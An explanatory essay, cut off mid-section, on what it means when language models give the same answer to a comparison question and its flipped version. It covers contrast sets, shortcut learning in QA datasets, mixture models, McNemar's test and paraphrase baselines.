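# What identical answers to flipped comparison questions show about language models

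## What is a flipped comparison pair, and what does answering it require?

A comparison question is about which of two things has more or less of some property, such as which river is longer, which film came out earlier or which country has more people. Researchers often put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large collections of text. The questions make good tests because the right answer is easy to look up and the reasoning is short. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* that the web has no direct comparison of most pairs of things, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer for a pair picked at random.

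One of their examples is "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The answer is the Nile, which is roughly 6,650 kilometres long, compared with 2,850 for the Danube. These lengths are approximate because they depend on where one puts the source and the mouth, but the uncertainty is too small to change which river is longer. Replacing "longer" with "shorter" changes the answer to the Danube.

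These two questions form a *flipped pair*, meaning that they ask about the same two things but cannot have the same correct answer. The *original question* is the one that somebody wrote first or a researcher found in a dataset, and the *flipped question* is its reversed version. The *comparing word* sets the direction of the comparison, here "longer" or "shorter".

Models sometimes name the same river in answer to both questions. Researchers have taken this as a sign that the model matched the phrasing of the question without comparing the rivers. Whether they are right depends partly on what a comparison involves.

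### The three steps of a comparison

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, broke the task down for reading comprehension, where the model gets a short passage along with the question. Their example was "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?", with a passage that dates the first film to 2003 and the second to 1932.

1. *Interpret the question.* "Came out" picks out the release date as the property, the two titles pick out the films, and "earlier" sets the target, which is the smaller of the two dates.
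2. *Find the two values.* The reader matches each title in the question to the same title in the passage and takes down 2003 for *Blind Shaft* and 1932 for *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.
3. *Compare them in the direction of the question.* The smaller of 2003 and 1932 is 1932, so the answer is *The Mask of Fu Manchu*.

Replacing "earlier" with "later", as Ray Choudhury and colleagues did in their experiments, changes very little. The films and their dates stay the same, but the answer is now the film with the later date, *Blind Shaft*. Anyone who answered the original question by comparing the two dates already has nearly everything needed to answer the flipped one, so it looks odd to get the first right and the second wrong.

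When there is no passage, the second step depends on memory, and the model has to recall the lengths of the Danube and the Nile from training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the task as retrieving a number for each of the two things and then comparing the numbers.

Answering a comparison question often doesn't require exact numbers, though. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. A person who knows neither latitude can still answer, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. So *resolving the comparison* here means reaching an answer that depends on both how the two things compare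 on the property in question and the direction of the question, even if the three steps aren't followed exactly. An answer that would have been the same if either the facts or the direction of the question were reversed doesn't meet this definition, even when it is correct.

### Three ways to flip a question

The most common way to flip a comparison question is to replace the comparing word with its opposite. Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, had people write 64 pairs of opposites, such as "more" and "less" or "younger" and "older", and used them to reverse questions automatically. Tafjord, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *QuaRTz*, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another, had crowd workers reverse questions by hand and called it "flipping". One worker's question was whether more rain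 causes wetter or drier land, and the flipped question was whether less rain causes wetter or drier land. They added flipped questions because each question came with a sentence of background knowledge ("More rain causes damper surfaces"), and workers tended to write questions that ran in the same direction as the sentence, so a program could score well by matching words between the two.

A second method is to negate the verb. Asai and Hajishirzi give the example "Which species is native to Asia, corokia or rhodotypos?" Rhodotypos grows wild in China, while corokia comes from New Zealand and Australia, so the answer is rhodotypos. If "is native" is changed to "is not native", the answer becomes corokia. A model in their study answered rhodotypos to both questions. Being native to Asia is not a matter of degree, so this is barely a comparison. The questions form a flipped pair only because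 exactly one of the plants is native to Asia. If both were, neither question would have a single right answer.

The third method keeps the comparing word and swaps the two things being compared in a yes-or-no question. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues include the question "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?", to which the answer is no. Swapping the two places changes the answer to yes.

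Swapping the two items reverses the correct answer only in the yes-or-no form. "Which river is longer, the Nile or the Danube?" has the same answer whichever river comes first, so a model should answer both versions the same way. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) calls this requirement commutativity and measures it as the share of all pairs in which a model's judgement stays the same after the swap.

Two reversals also cancel out. "Which river is not shorter, the Danube or the Nile?" contains an opposite and a negation, so the answer is the Nile again. If we swap Lota and Buffalo and also change "larger" to "smaller", the answer is no again. Asai and Hajishirzi had to include this rule in their procedure for questions about causes and effects, where reversing either the cause or the effect reverses the answer and reversing both restores it.

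What counts as an identical answer depends on how the question is flipped. With an opposite word or a negation, the model names the same entity (the field's term for a named thing) both times, such as the Nile. With a swap, it answers "yes" both times or "no" both times. These are different kinds of contradiction. Answering "the Nile" twice implies that the Nile is both the longer and the shorter river, while answering "yes" twice implies that each river is longer than the other.

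Answering "no" twice is a contradiction only if the two things differ in the quality being compared. If two films came out on the same day, neither came out later than the other, and "no" is right both times. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore kept release dates at least two years apart and used a language model to screen out pairs for which the same answer could be right both times.

### Four outcomes

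When a pair has only two possible answers, a model's two replies can fall out in four ways.

| Outcome | "Which is longer?", then "Which is shorter?" | "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?", then "Is the Danube longer than the Nile?" | Identical answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Nile, Danube | yes, no | no |
| Original-only | Nile, Nile | yes, yes | yes |
| Flipped-only | Danube, Danube | no, no | yes |
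| Both wrong | Danube, Nile | no, yes | no |

A model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair always gets exactly one right, because each of the two possible answers is correct for only one of the questions. If it did this for every pair, it would score exactly 50 percent over all the questions and would never get a whole pair right.

A model in the both-wrong row may still have compared the values correctly. Suppose it had the two lengths reversed, with the Danube as the longer river. It would answer "the Danube" and then "the Nile", and miss both questions because of a mistake in the second step, finding the values. The direction of the question would still have shaped its answers, which we can't say of a model that repeats "the Nile" and gets one of the two right.

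Separate scores for the two wordings hide most of this. Write B for the share of pairs with both right, O for original-only, F for flipped-only and W for both wrong, so that the four add up to 1. Then:

- accuracy on the original questions = B + O
- accuracy on the flipped questions = B + F
- share of identical answers = O + F

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on the originals and 60 percent on the flipped versions. If B is 60 percent, the highest it can be, then O is 20, F is 0, and the model contradicts itself by giving identical answers on 20 percent of the pairs. If B is 40 percent, then O is 40, F is 20, and the model contradicts itself on 60 percent of the pairs. The two accuracies therefore don't determine how often the model contradicts itself. The gap between them doesn't help much either, because it equals O minus F, which is zero whenever O and F are equal, however large they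 are.

The fourfold division fails when more than two answers are possible. A model that replies "the Amazon" to both questions has given identical answers and is wrong both times. Asai and Hajishirzi's cause-and-effect questions had a third option, "no effect", which, when correct, stays correct after a flip.

### Contrast sets and the both-right rate

The remedy is to score each pair as a unit. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed this for language tests in general. A *contrast set* consists of an original test item and versions of it with small edits that usually change the correct answer. They wanted experts, preferably the dataset's creators, to write the edits without watching how any particular model responded. A model is "contrast consistent" on a set if it gets every item right, including the original.

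A flipped pair is a small contrast set with a single edit, which must change the correct answer. The *both-right rate* is the share of flipped pairs in which the model gets both questions right, the quantity B above. Papers often call this consistency or contrast consistency, but Asai and Hajishirzi use "symmetric consistency" for a weaker requirement, that a model should give opposite answers to the original and flipped questions, whether or not either answer is correct. The model that has the two river lengths backwards meets this requirement on every pair, yet its both-right rate is zero.

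Scoring by sets can give much lower results than scoring by individual questions. Gardner and colleagues edited questions from DROP, a reading-comprehension test that involves a lot of counting and ordering. Some edits were flips, such as "shortest" to "longest" or "later" to "earlier", while others added a step of reasoning or rearranged events. A system designed for DROP scored 79.9 on the original test and 54.2 on the edited questions. It got everything right in 39.0 percent of the sets.

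Paraphrasing a question is a different test from flipping it, because a paraphrase must keep the correct answer the same and a flip must change it. Lehmann and colleagues used both. "Which river is longer?" and "Which river extends further?" are paraphrases, while "Which river is shorter?" is a flip of either. A model whose answers didn't depend on the wording would pass every paraphrase test and fail every flip. A model whose answers could change with any rewording would do badly on paraphrases, but it would sometimes change its answer on flips and so appear to have responded to the reversed meaning. Distinguishing such changes from real responses to the flip requires the *paraphrase baseline*, which is how often a model changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning does not.

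### Surface cues and biases

A *surface cue* is a feature of the wording, the order or the names that predicts the answer without settling the comparison. Chan and colleagues give two examples in the question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil has about fifteen times the area of France. But France comes first in the question and appears about three times as often in the text they studied, the training data for the OLMo-2 family of open models.

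*Position bias* is a tendency to choose the option in a given position, such as the first, regardless of what it is. An *entity prior* is a tendency to name one of the two things, often the better known, regardless of what is asked about them. Either could lead a model to answer "France" both here and when the comparing word is "smaller". The second answer would be correct, so the pair would count as flipped-only. Yes-or-no questions can also show *answer-word bias*, a tendency to say "yes" or to say "no" regardless of the question. A model with a strong enough bias towards "no" will say "no" when asked whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, and again when asked the reverse.

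## Why is the same answer to both wordings read as reliance on phrasing?

Asai and Hajishirzi drew this inference in 2020 after finding that a model that did well on comparison questions contradicted itself on about two thirds of them. Most of their paper is about how to train the contradictions away. They explain the cause in only a few sentences, so the reader has to piece the argument together from their rule, their numbers and two examples.

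### The rule and the flips

Their rule is symmetric consistency, which requires opposite answers to the original and flipped questions. Write q for a question, p for the passage that comes with it and a for the model's answer, and write q′ and a′ for the flipped question and the opposite answer. Then the rule is:

(q, p, a) → (q′, p, a′)

To flip questions in bulk, they listed the 500 most frequent verbs, the 500 most frequent adjectives and 50 verb phrases in the training questions of two datasets. Annotators picked out the words that have a direction, such as "increase" or "earlier", and wrote an opposite for each, which gave the 64 pairs. A program then swapped each word for its opposite wherever it occurred. It also added "not" to questions that fitted a template such as "which ... is", or removed an existing "not".

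The flipped question needs a correct answer too. For questions about two named things, the program found both names by matching the question against the titles of the articles in the passage, then took the name that wasn't the original answer. This works only if exactly one of the two fits the original question. One flipped question asks which of two magazines, *Golf Magazine* or *El Nuevo Cojo*, is not owned by Time Inc. According to the passage, Time Inc. owns *Golf Magazine*, but it doesn't mention who owns *El Nuevo Cojo*. The program's answer, *El Nuevo Cojo*, is a sensible guess.

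### The results on three datasets

They tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that is small by present standards, after training it further on each of three datasets. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia articles, and some of the questions compare two things. *QuaRel* (2018), a forerunner of QuaRTz, has 2,771 multiple-choice questions about how one quantity affects another, such as whether the sun would look larger from Earth or from Mercury. WIQA has questions about how a change would affect a process, such as whether a tsunami would cause more weathering of wood.

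| Dataset | Score on original questions | Rule violations | Rule violations after training with flipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (comparisons) | 75.5 F1 | 65.2% | 6.3% |
| QuaRel | 80.0% accuracy | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| WIQA | 77.5% accuracy | 12.0% | 6.0% |

F1 is a score that gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The violation rate is the percentage of examples on which the model's answers break the rule. For WIQA, it also covers a second rule, that if A leads to more B and B leads to more C, then A leads to more C. RoBERTa's answers broke the symmetric rule on 13.9 percent of the WIQA examples that tested it.

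The violation rate can include pairs of answers that differ. On QuaRel, every violation is a repeated answer, because there are only two options. On HotpotQA, the model extracts its answer from the passage, so it can also break the rule by naming one of the two things being compared the first time and giving an unrelated phrase the second time. Asai and Hajishirzi don't report how many violations were of this kind, though both HotpotQA examples they discuss are repeated answers.

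We can still estimate how often the model got the original question right and the flipped one wrong. A pair with two right answers obeys the rule, so at most 34.8 percent of the HotpotQA pairs had both right. The model got about 75.5 percent of the originals right, so it must have gotten the flipped question wrong after getting the original right in at least 40.7 percent of the pairs, which is more than three fifths of all the violations. This estimate is rough because it treats F1 as plain accuracy and assumes that both figures cover the same questions. *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension* (Dua, Dasigi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap for another model, which answered 70.9 percent of HotpotQA comparison questions exactly right but got both questions right in 51.2 percent of pairs.

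The same calculation is uninformative for QuaRel. RoBERTa got about 20 percent of the original questions wrong and contradicted itself on 19.2 percent of pairs, so in principle nearly every contradiction could have been a pair in which it answered only the flipped question correctly.

### Two repeated answers

One question that Asai and Hajishirzi present as requiring world knowledge is "Who has more scope of profession, B. Reeves Eason or Albert S. Rogell?" The passage describes Eason as a film director, actor and screenwriter, and Rogell only as a film director. RoBERTa correctly answered Eason, and gave the same answer when "more" became "less". The phrase "scope of profession" is odd, but the flipped question takes no knowledge that the original didn't, because both can be answered by comparing Eason's three professions with Rogell's one.

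In the other example, a pair of questions about corokia and rhodotypos, RoBERTa answered rhodotypos both times. The paper concluded from this that the model "strongly relies on surface matching", meaning it matched the words "native to" in the question with the same words in the passage. More generally, the paper suggested that the model exploited statistical patterns in the questions.

I don't think the example supports quite that much.

 

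Both plants' descriptions contain the words "native to", so matching those words can't decide between them. The model must have chosen rhodotypos for some other reason, perhaps a learned association between Asia and China, where it grows, and that is close to knowing the relevant fact. The pair does show that adding "not" didn't change the answer.

The flipped question also asks for a negated selection rather than a graded comparison. A model could fail at negation and still handle "shorter" correctly, or the reverse. Asai and Hajishirzi don't report separate violation rates for opposites and negations.

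### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the inference runs as follows:

1. The two questions have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both is wrong once.
2. A model that compared the two things using a stable false belief about them would give two different wrong answers. So a false belief is not the cause.
3. The answer therefore did not follow the direction of the question.
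4. The repeated answer is usually right for the original wording, so the process that produces it seems to be fitted to that wording.

If two questions really are a flipped pair, it follows logically that one of two identical answers must be wrong. But that condition is an empirical matter, and the magazine example shows how an automatic flip can leave it in doubt.

A false belief about which river is longer would not make a model answer "the Nile" to both questions. "Belief" here means only that the model uses the same values for both. Suppose it has a length for each river, right or wrong, and names the river with the larger number when asked which is longer and the one with the smaller number when asked which is shorter. As long as the numbers differ, the two answers will differ, however inaccurate the numbers are. A model with the two lengths reversed, for example, would swap the correct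 answers and get both questions wrong.

Naming the same river as both the longer and the shorter one can rule out the most ordinary explanation of a wrong answer, that the model had its facts wrong. This holds only if the model has a different length for each river and understands the question. If it has no length for either river, or the same vague impression of both, something else has to settle the answer, such as which name comes first or which is more familiar. A model that treats "shorter" as if it meant "longer" will name the Nile twice even with both lengths correct.

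This reading also assumes that the model's belief is stable. A model might recall 2,850 kilometres for the Danube when answering one question and 7,000 when answering the next. It could then follow the direction of both questions and still name the same river. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compares a model's answers to the same questions in different languages, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The model was always more consistent where its English answer was correct than where it was wrong, so its mistakes were less stable. The paper also argues that a repeated mistake is better evidence of a stable underlying representation than a repeated success, because a model can arrive at the right answer separately in each language. By the same reasoning, a model that says the Danube is longer and the Nile is shorter gives fairly good evidence of a stable false belief,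 though two unlucky guesses would look the same. Unstable recall matters less when the facts are in a passage, as in HotpotQA, because the model has the same text both times.

If these conditions hold, the direction of the question made no difference to the answer, but the model may still have made a comparison. For example, a model that always names the longer river, whatever the question asks, has to compare the lengths to do so. It is therefore safer to conclude from a repeated answer that the model ignored the direction than that it matched the phrasing and compared nothing.

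In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) note a similar limit on what their own paired tests can show. They describe the order of a row of people and then reword the description without changing its meaning, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". A model that gets only one version right has not applied the ordering rule reliably. But as with a flipped pair, the answers don't reveal whether the model misread the wording or read it correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

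One pair of questions also can't show whether the direction of the comparison never affects the model's answers or just didn't this time, which takes many questions to establish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) separates two quantities that a single accuracy figure combines: a model's leaning towards one answer and its sensitivity to whether a question is phrased positively or negatively.

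The last premise is entirely empirical, and it connects repeated answers to phrasing. If repeated answers were right for the flipped wording as often as for the original, there would be no evidence linking them to the original. On HotpotQA, they were right more often for the original wording. At least 40.7 percent of pairs were answered correctly only in the original wording, and at most 24.5 percent only in the flipped wording.

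QuaRTz gives a clearer case. Tafjord and colleagues tested a version of BERT, the model on which RoBERTa was based, trained on general science questions. It scored 76.0 percent on the original questions and 33.2 percent on the flipped ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. A score that far below chance means the model systematically chose the answer that had been right before the flip. The share of pairs in which it got only the original question right must have been 42.8 percentage points higher than the share in which it got only the flipped question right.

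Even so, "fitted to the original wording" can describe several behaviors. If question writers usually ask for the larger or more famous thing, a model that simply prefers famous names will also do well on the original questions and badly on the flipped ones.

### Why researchers expected shortcuts

Asai and Hajishirzi had good reason to suspect the datasets, because by 2020 several groups had found shortcuts in question answering, some using a cruder version of the same test. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) defines a shortcut as a statistical correlation in the data that lets a model score well without learning everything the task is supposed to teach.

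Rychalska, Basaj and colleagues (2018), in *Does it care what you asked?*, used SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They replaced the verbs in the questions with opposites where they could find them, so that a question about how many teams participate in a basketball tournament became one about how many drop out. The system they tested kept its answer in 90.5 percent of cases, and its average confidence fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. They attributed this to how SQuAD is built. A particular name or noun usually occurs in only one sentence of a paragraph, so a system can find the answer from the nouns without using the verb.

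A flipped comparison question is a fairer test than these because its correct answer is one of the two names in the question. A paragraph about the tournament may well not include the number of teams that dropped out, and a system that has to pick some phrase might as well pick the same one as before.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT separately on five datasets and then negated every test question. Four of the five models returned the original answer between 48 and 94 percent of the time. The fifth, trained on a later version of SQuAD, did so less than 3 percent of the time. But it could do well without understanding negation. In its training data, 85 percent of the questions containing "n't" had no answer in the paragraph, so the model could treat "n't" as a sign that a question was unanswerable.

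The evidence is more mixed for HotpotQA's comparison questions. Yang and colleagues gave workers two articles from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and asked for a question comparing them. They warned that "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" is not an ideal question, because someone who has read only the article on Iron Maiden can answer it. The corokia question can also be answered from just one of its two articles.

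Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that read each article separately and so could not compare two of them. It scored 70.5 F1 on questions like which of two writers was from England, which made up 17 percent of the comparison questions. It scored 54.5, near chance, on questions like whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, which made up 45 percent. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found word-matching shortcuts in 26 of 50 HotpotQA questions that link one fact to another, but they excluded comparison questions because Wikipedia rarely has a sentence that states the comparison outright.

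Matching words within a single article is therefore a poor explanation of RoBERTa's 75.5 on comparisons, even allowing for the eight irrelevant articles that the model in Min and colleagues' study was also given. A more plausible shortcut for born-first questions is to find the date in each of the two articles and name the person with the earlier one. This works when the question asks who was born first or who is older, but it gives the same name when the question asks who was born last.

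Little in the training data would have discouraged this habit. HotpotQA and QuaRel had no training questions paired with flipped versions. Comparison questions can also use a narrow set of comparing words, and the sample that Ray Choudhury and colleagues flipped had only six. WIQA, which had 3,238 examples with a flipped counterpart, had the lowest violation rate of the three datasets, but it differs from the others in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the pairs helped.

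Tafjord and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they varied the training questions. The people writing questions for QuaRTz reversed the direction of the background sentence only 10 percent of the time when they weren't asked to. Models trained only on those questions scored below chance on the flipped ones. Models trained on equal numbers of original and flipped questions scored similarly on both.

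### What training on flipped questions changed

Asai and Hajishirzi got a larger effect on HotpotQA with relatively few flipped questions. They trained RoBERTa on about 90,000 ordinary questions, then continued training with 3,538 flipped ones added. Violations fell from 65.2 to 6.3 percent, while F1 rose only from 75.5 to 78.0. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) points out that a model can become more consistent just by becoming more accurate, but a 2.5-point gain in F1 is far too small to account for a 59-point fall in violations.

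They also tried a penalty for giving the correct answers to the two wordings different probabilities:

penalty = |log p(a | q, p) − log p(a′ | q′, p)|

Here a and a′ are the correct answers to the original and flipped questions. The penalty is zero when the model is equally confident in both. It reduced violations on QuaRel further, from 13.3 to 10.3 percent, but violations on HotpotQA rose slightly, to 7.2 percent.

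In a control experiment on QuaRel and WIQA, RoBERTa was trained with ordinary paraphrases in place of flipped questions. On WIQA this didn't reduce violations, which were 12.3 percent compared with 12.0 percent for the untreated model. On QuaRel, however, paraphrases cut violations from 19.2 to 14.5 percent, which was most of the reduction achieved with flipped questions. Some of the QuaRel contradictions may therefore have had less to do with direction than with the model having seen only about 2,000 training questions. There is no such control for HotpotQA, where violations fell much more.

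The HotpotQA result is good evidence that RoBERTa could learn to answer the two wordings differently and that its original training had not required it to. It is less clear what RoBERTa learned, because the program flipped questions using a short list of opposites and a few templates for "not". A model could remove most of the contradictions by learning to switch to the other name whenever it saw "less" or "not".

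## How many identical answers would guessing and faulty questions produce?

A model that answered by coin toss would name the same river twice in half of all flipped pairs, even though it wasn't matching any phrasing. So before interpreting repeated answers, we need to know how many to expect from guessing, general instability and mistakes in the questions.

### The chance level

Suppose that a model gets an original question right with probability p and a flipped question right with probability q, and that each question has two possible answers. Suppose also that its errors are independent, so getting one question right makes it no more or less likely to get the other right. It repeats itself whenever it gets exactly one of the two right:

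identical-answer rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For a model that guesses, p and q are both 0.5, so it gives identical answers on 50 percent of pairs. A model that is right 80 percent of the time on each wording gives identical answers on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of pairs. Even at 95 percent accuracy, the rate is 9.5 percent.

The same formula can be written as ½ − ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1), which makes it easier to see that independent errors push the rate above 50 percent only when the model beats chance on one wording and does worse than chance on the other. RoBERTa's 65.2 percent on HotpotQA comparisons is therefore too high to come from guessing between the two names, although some of the answers counted as violations may have been unrelated phrases.

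Independence is a poor assumption, though, because some pairs are easier than others. A model might answer both wordings correctly on 60 percent of pairs and guess on the rest. It would also be right 80 percent of the time on each wording (60 plus half of 40), but it would give identical answers on only 20 percent of pairs, compared with the 32 percent expected under independence. The rate of identical answers for such a model equals its error rate, whatever share of pairs it guesses on.

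Asai and Hajishirzi found that RoBERTa's error rate on the original QuaRel questions nearly matched its rate of contradictions. They don't report its error rate on the flipped questions, but if it was similar, then knowing some answers and guessing the others would account for nearly all of its contradictions.

### Separating guesses from stuck answers

A slightly richer calculation allows for both guessing and attachment to the original wording. It is a *mixture model*, a statistical description in which the data come from several groups in unknown proportions. Assume that every pair falls into one of four groups:

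- *Resolved.* The language model compares the two things correctly and gets both questions right.
- *Stable false belief.* It compares them using the same wrong facts both times and gets both questions wrong.
- *Stuck.* It gives the original question's correct answer to both questions, so the pair is original-only.
- *Guessed.* It tosses a fair coin for each question, so a quarter of these pairs land in each of the four outcomes.

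Write r, w, s and g for the shares of these groups, in that order, and B, O, F and W for the observed shares of pairs that are both right, original-only, flipped-only and both wrong. Then:

- B = r + g/4
- O = s + g/4
- F = g/4
- W = w + g/4

Only guessing produces flipped-only pairs, so g = 4F. Guessing also adds F to each of the other three shares, so r = B − F, s = O − F and w = W − F. The stuck share, s, therefore equals the model's accuracy on the original wording minus its accuracy on the flipped wording.

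In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 pairs of questions. It gets both right in 520 pairs, only the original in 300, only the flipped one in 80, and neither in 100.

| Group | Both right | Original-only | Flipped-only | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 440 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 440 |
| Stuck | 0 | 220 | 0 | 0 | 220 |
| Stable false belief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Guessed | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
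| Observed total | 520 | 300 | 80 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model gives identical answers on 380 pairs, but guessing accounts for 160 of these. Guessing also accounts for 80 of the 520 pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly.

The model is stuck on more than a fifth of the pairs, but the chance formula alone would not show this. The model is right on 82 percent of the originals and 60 percent of the flipped questions, so independent errors would give identical answers on 43.6 percent of pairs. The observed figure is lower, at 38 percent, so someone who compared only these two numbers might conclude that nothing was wrong.

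All of this depends on the assumptions, and some of them are easy to break:

- **The guesses are fair.** If the model leans towards the original's answer and names it 60 percent of the time when guessing, 36 percent of guessed pairs will be original-only and 16 percent flipped-only. The calculation then counts a fifth of the guessed pairs as stuck.
- **The model is never stuck on the flipped question's answer.** Position bias would break this assumption, since the first option is sometimes the original's answer and sometimes the flipped question's.
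- **A model that resolves one wording resolves the other.** Suppose instead that it understands "longer" but has to guess at "shorter". The same four totals then fit 220 pairs resolved in both wordings, 440 resolved in the original and guessed in the flipped version, 20 with a false belief and 320 guessed throughout. No pair is stuck at all.
- **The answer key is correct.**

A negative share is a sign that at least one assumption has failed, unless it is small enough to be due to chance. For example, if there are more flipped-only pairs than both-wrong pairs, the calculation gives a negative number of false beliefs. The guesses may not be fair and independent, or the model may sometimes be stuck on the flipped question's answer. But the alternative in the third item fits the totals perfectly, so the totals can't rule it out.

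### McNemar's test

Even if a model had no attachment to the original wording, the numbers of original-only and flipped-only pairs would rarely be exactly equal. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the difference is too large to be luck. With O and F now standing for numbers of pairs, the statistic is:

z = (O − F) / √(O + F)

If both kinds of pair are equally likely, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 percent of the time. In the invented example, z is 220/√380, or about 11.3, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The formula leaves out pairs with both answers right or both wrong, because they favour neither wording.

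With only 50 pairs in the same proportions, 15 would be original-only and 4 flipped-only, and z would be 2.5. For numbers this small, we can also calculate the probability directly. The chance that 19 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 15 to 4, in either direction, is 1.9 percent.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact calculation was too cautious. Its false-alarm rate is supposed to be at most 5 percent but never exceeded 3.7 percent, so it also misses real differences. They recommend either the plain formula, whose false-alarm rate reached 5.4 percent at worst, or a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. The mid-p version gives 1.2 percent for the 15-to-4 split.

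Language-model researchers don't always follow this advice. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the test to compare two measurements on the same pairs, but applies a "continuity correction" that subtracts 1 from the difference. Fagerland and colleagues found the corrected test about as overcautious as the exact test. The choice makes little difference when there are hundreds of repeated answers.

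Repeated answers can be common even when the result is near zero. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a comparison of two language models on the same test. On 241 questions, only one of the two was right, and the models' shares of these questions differed by just 1. Detecting a difference that small would take about 2.4 million questions. If a flipped-pair test produced the same split, the model would have contradicted itself 241 times with no sign of favouring the original wording.

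The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the Nile appears in twenty of them, one quirk in how a model answers questions about the Nile could produce twenty similar results, and the evidence would look stronger than it is.

### The paraphrase baseline

Language models sometimes change their answers after rewordings that shouldn't matter, so a change after a flip may have nothing to do with the new meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped gender words, such as "he" for "she", in 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They had selected questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't affect the answer. A small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), changed its answer on 14.9 percent of them.

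Paraphrasing changed the model's answers about as often as swapping gender did, even though the effect of the swap looks like gender bias. When another model reworded one randomly chosen sentence in each question while keeping its meaning, the answer changed on 14.1 percent of questions, and the difference from the gender swap was well within chance. For a larger version with 70 billion parameters, the answer changed on 7.4 percent of questions after the gender swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

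Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the gender swap by the share of tokens changed, because they had found that larger rewordings changed more answers. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. When asked whether a patient could manage at home, a Llama model changed its answer 6 percent of the time when paraphrases altered 5 percent of the tokens and 14 percent of the time when they altered 60 percent. A flip that replaces one word should therefore be compared with a paraphrase that also replaces only one. For "Which river is longer?", that could be "Which river is lengthier?"

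They then used the method to recheck an earlier study that had reported that models' medical advice was sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, and all five involved the smaller of two models and texts rewritten in colourful language. The tests used only 100 patient descriptions, so they could have missed small effects. Paraphrases that accidentally change the meaning also raise the baseline, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

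To check that the method could detect a real effect, they swapped the gender words again and asked "Is this patient male?" This time the swap changed the correct answer, as in a flipped pair. The two Llama models changed their answers 87 and 96 percent of the time, 84 and 96 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

In the MedQA experiment, a changed answer was a mistake, and the baseline showed how many of those mistakes had nothing to do with gender. On a flipped pair, the model should change its answer, so the baseline helps show how many of its successes are luck. The model in the invented example changed its answer on 620 pairs, with both answers right on 520 and both wrong on 100. If the mixture calculation is correct, guessing produced 160 of those changes, and half of them happened to be right.

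The paraphrase baseline can also test the calculation. A model that is guessing changes its answer after half of all paraphrases, so 320 guessed pairs should produce a baseline of about 16 percent, provided the model is stable on everything else. If the measured baseline were only 4 percent, it would allow for only about 80 guessed pairs, or 20 in each outcome, and 60 of the 80 flipped-only pairs would need another explanation. The model might be stuck on the flipped question's answer in those 60 and on the original's answer in 280. The difference would still be 220, but the total number of stuck pairs would be 340, far more than the simple calculation suggested.

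### Why ask each question several times?

Models can also change their answers when the question stays the same. They usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave models a general-knowledge test with four options per question, asking each question ten times. They called a model "sure" of an answer if it gave that answer at least nine times.

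| Model and temperature | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Unsure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 0.3 | 58% | 22% | 21% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 1.0 | 43% | 7% | 50% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 80.5% |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101.)

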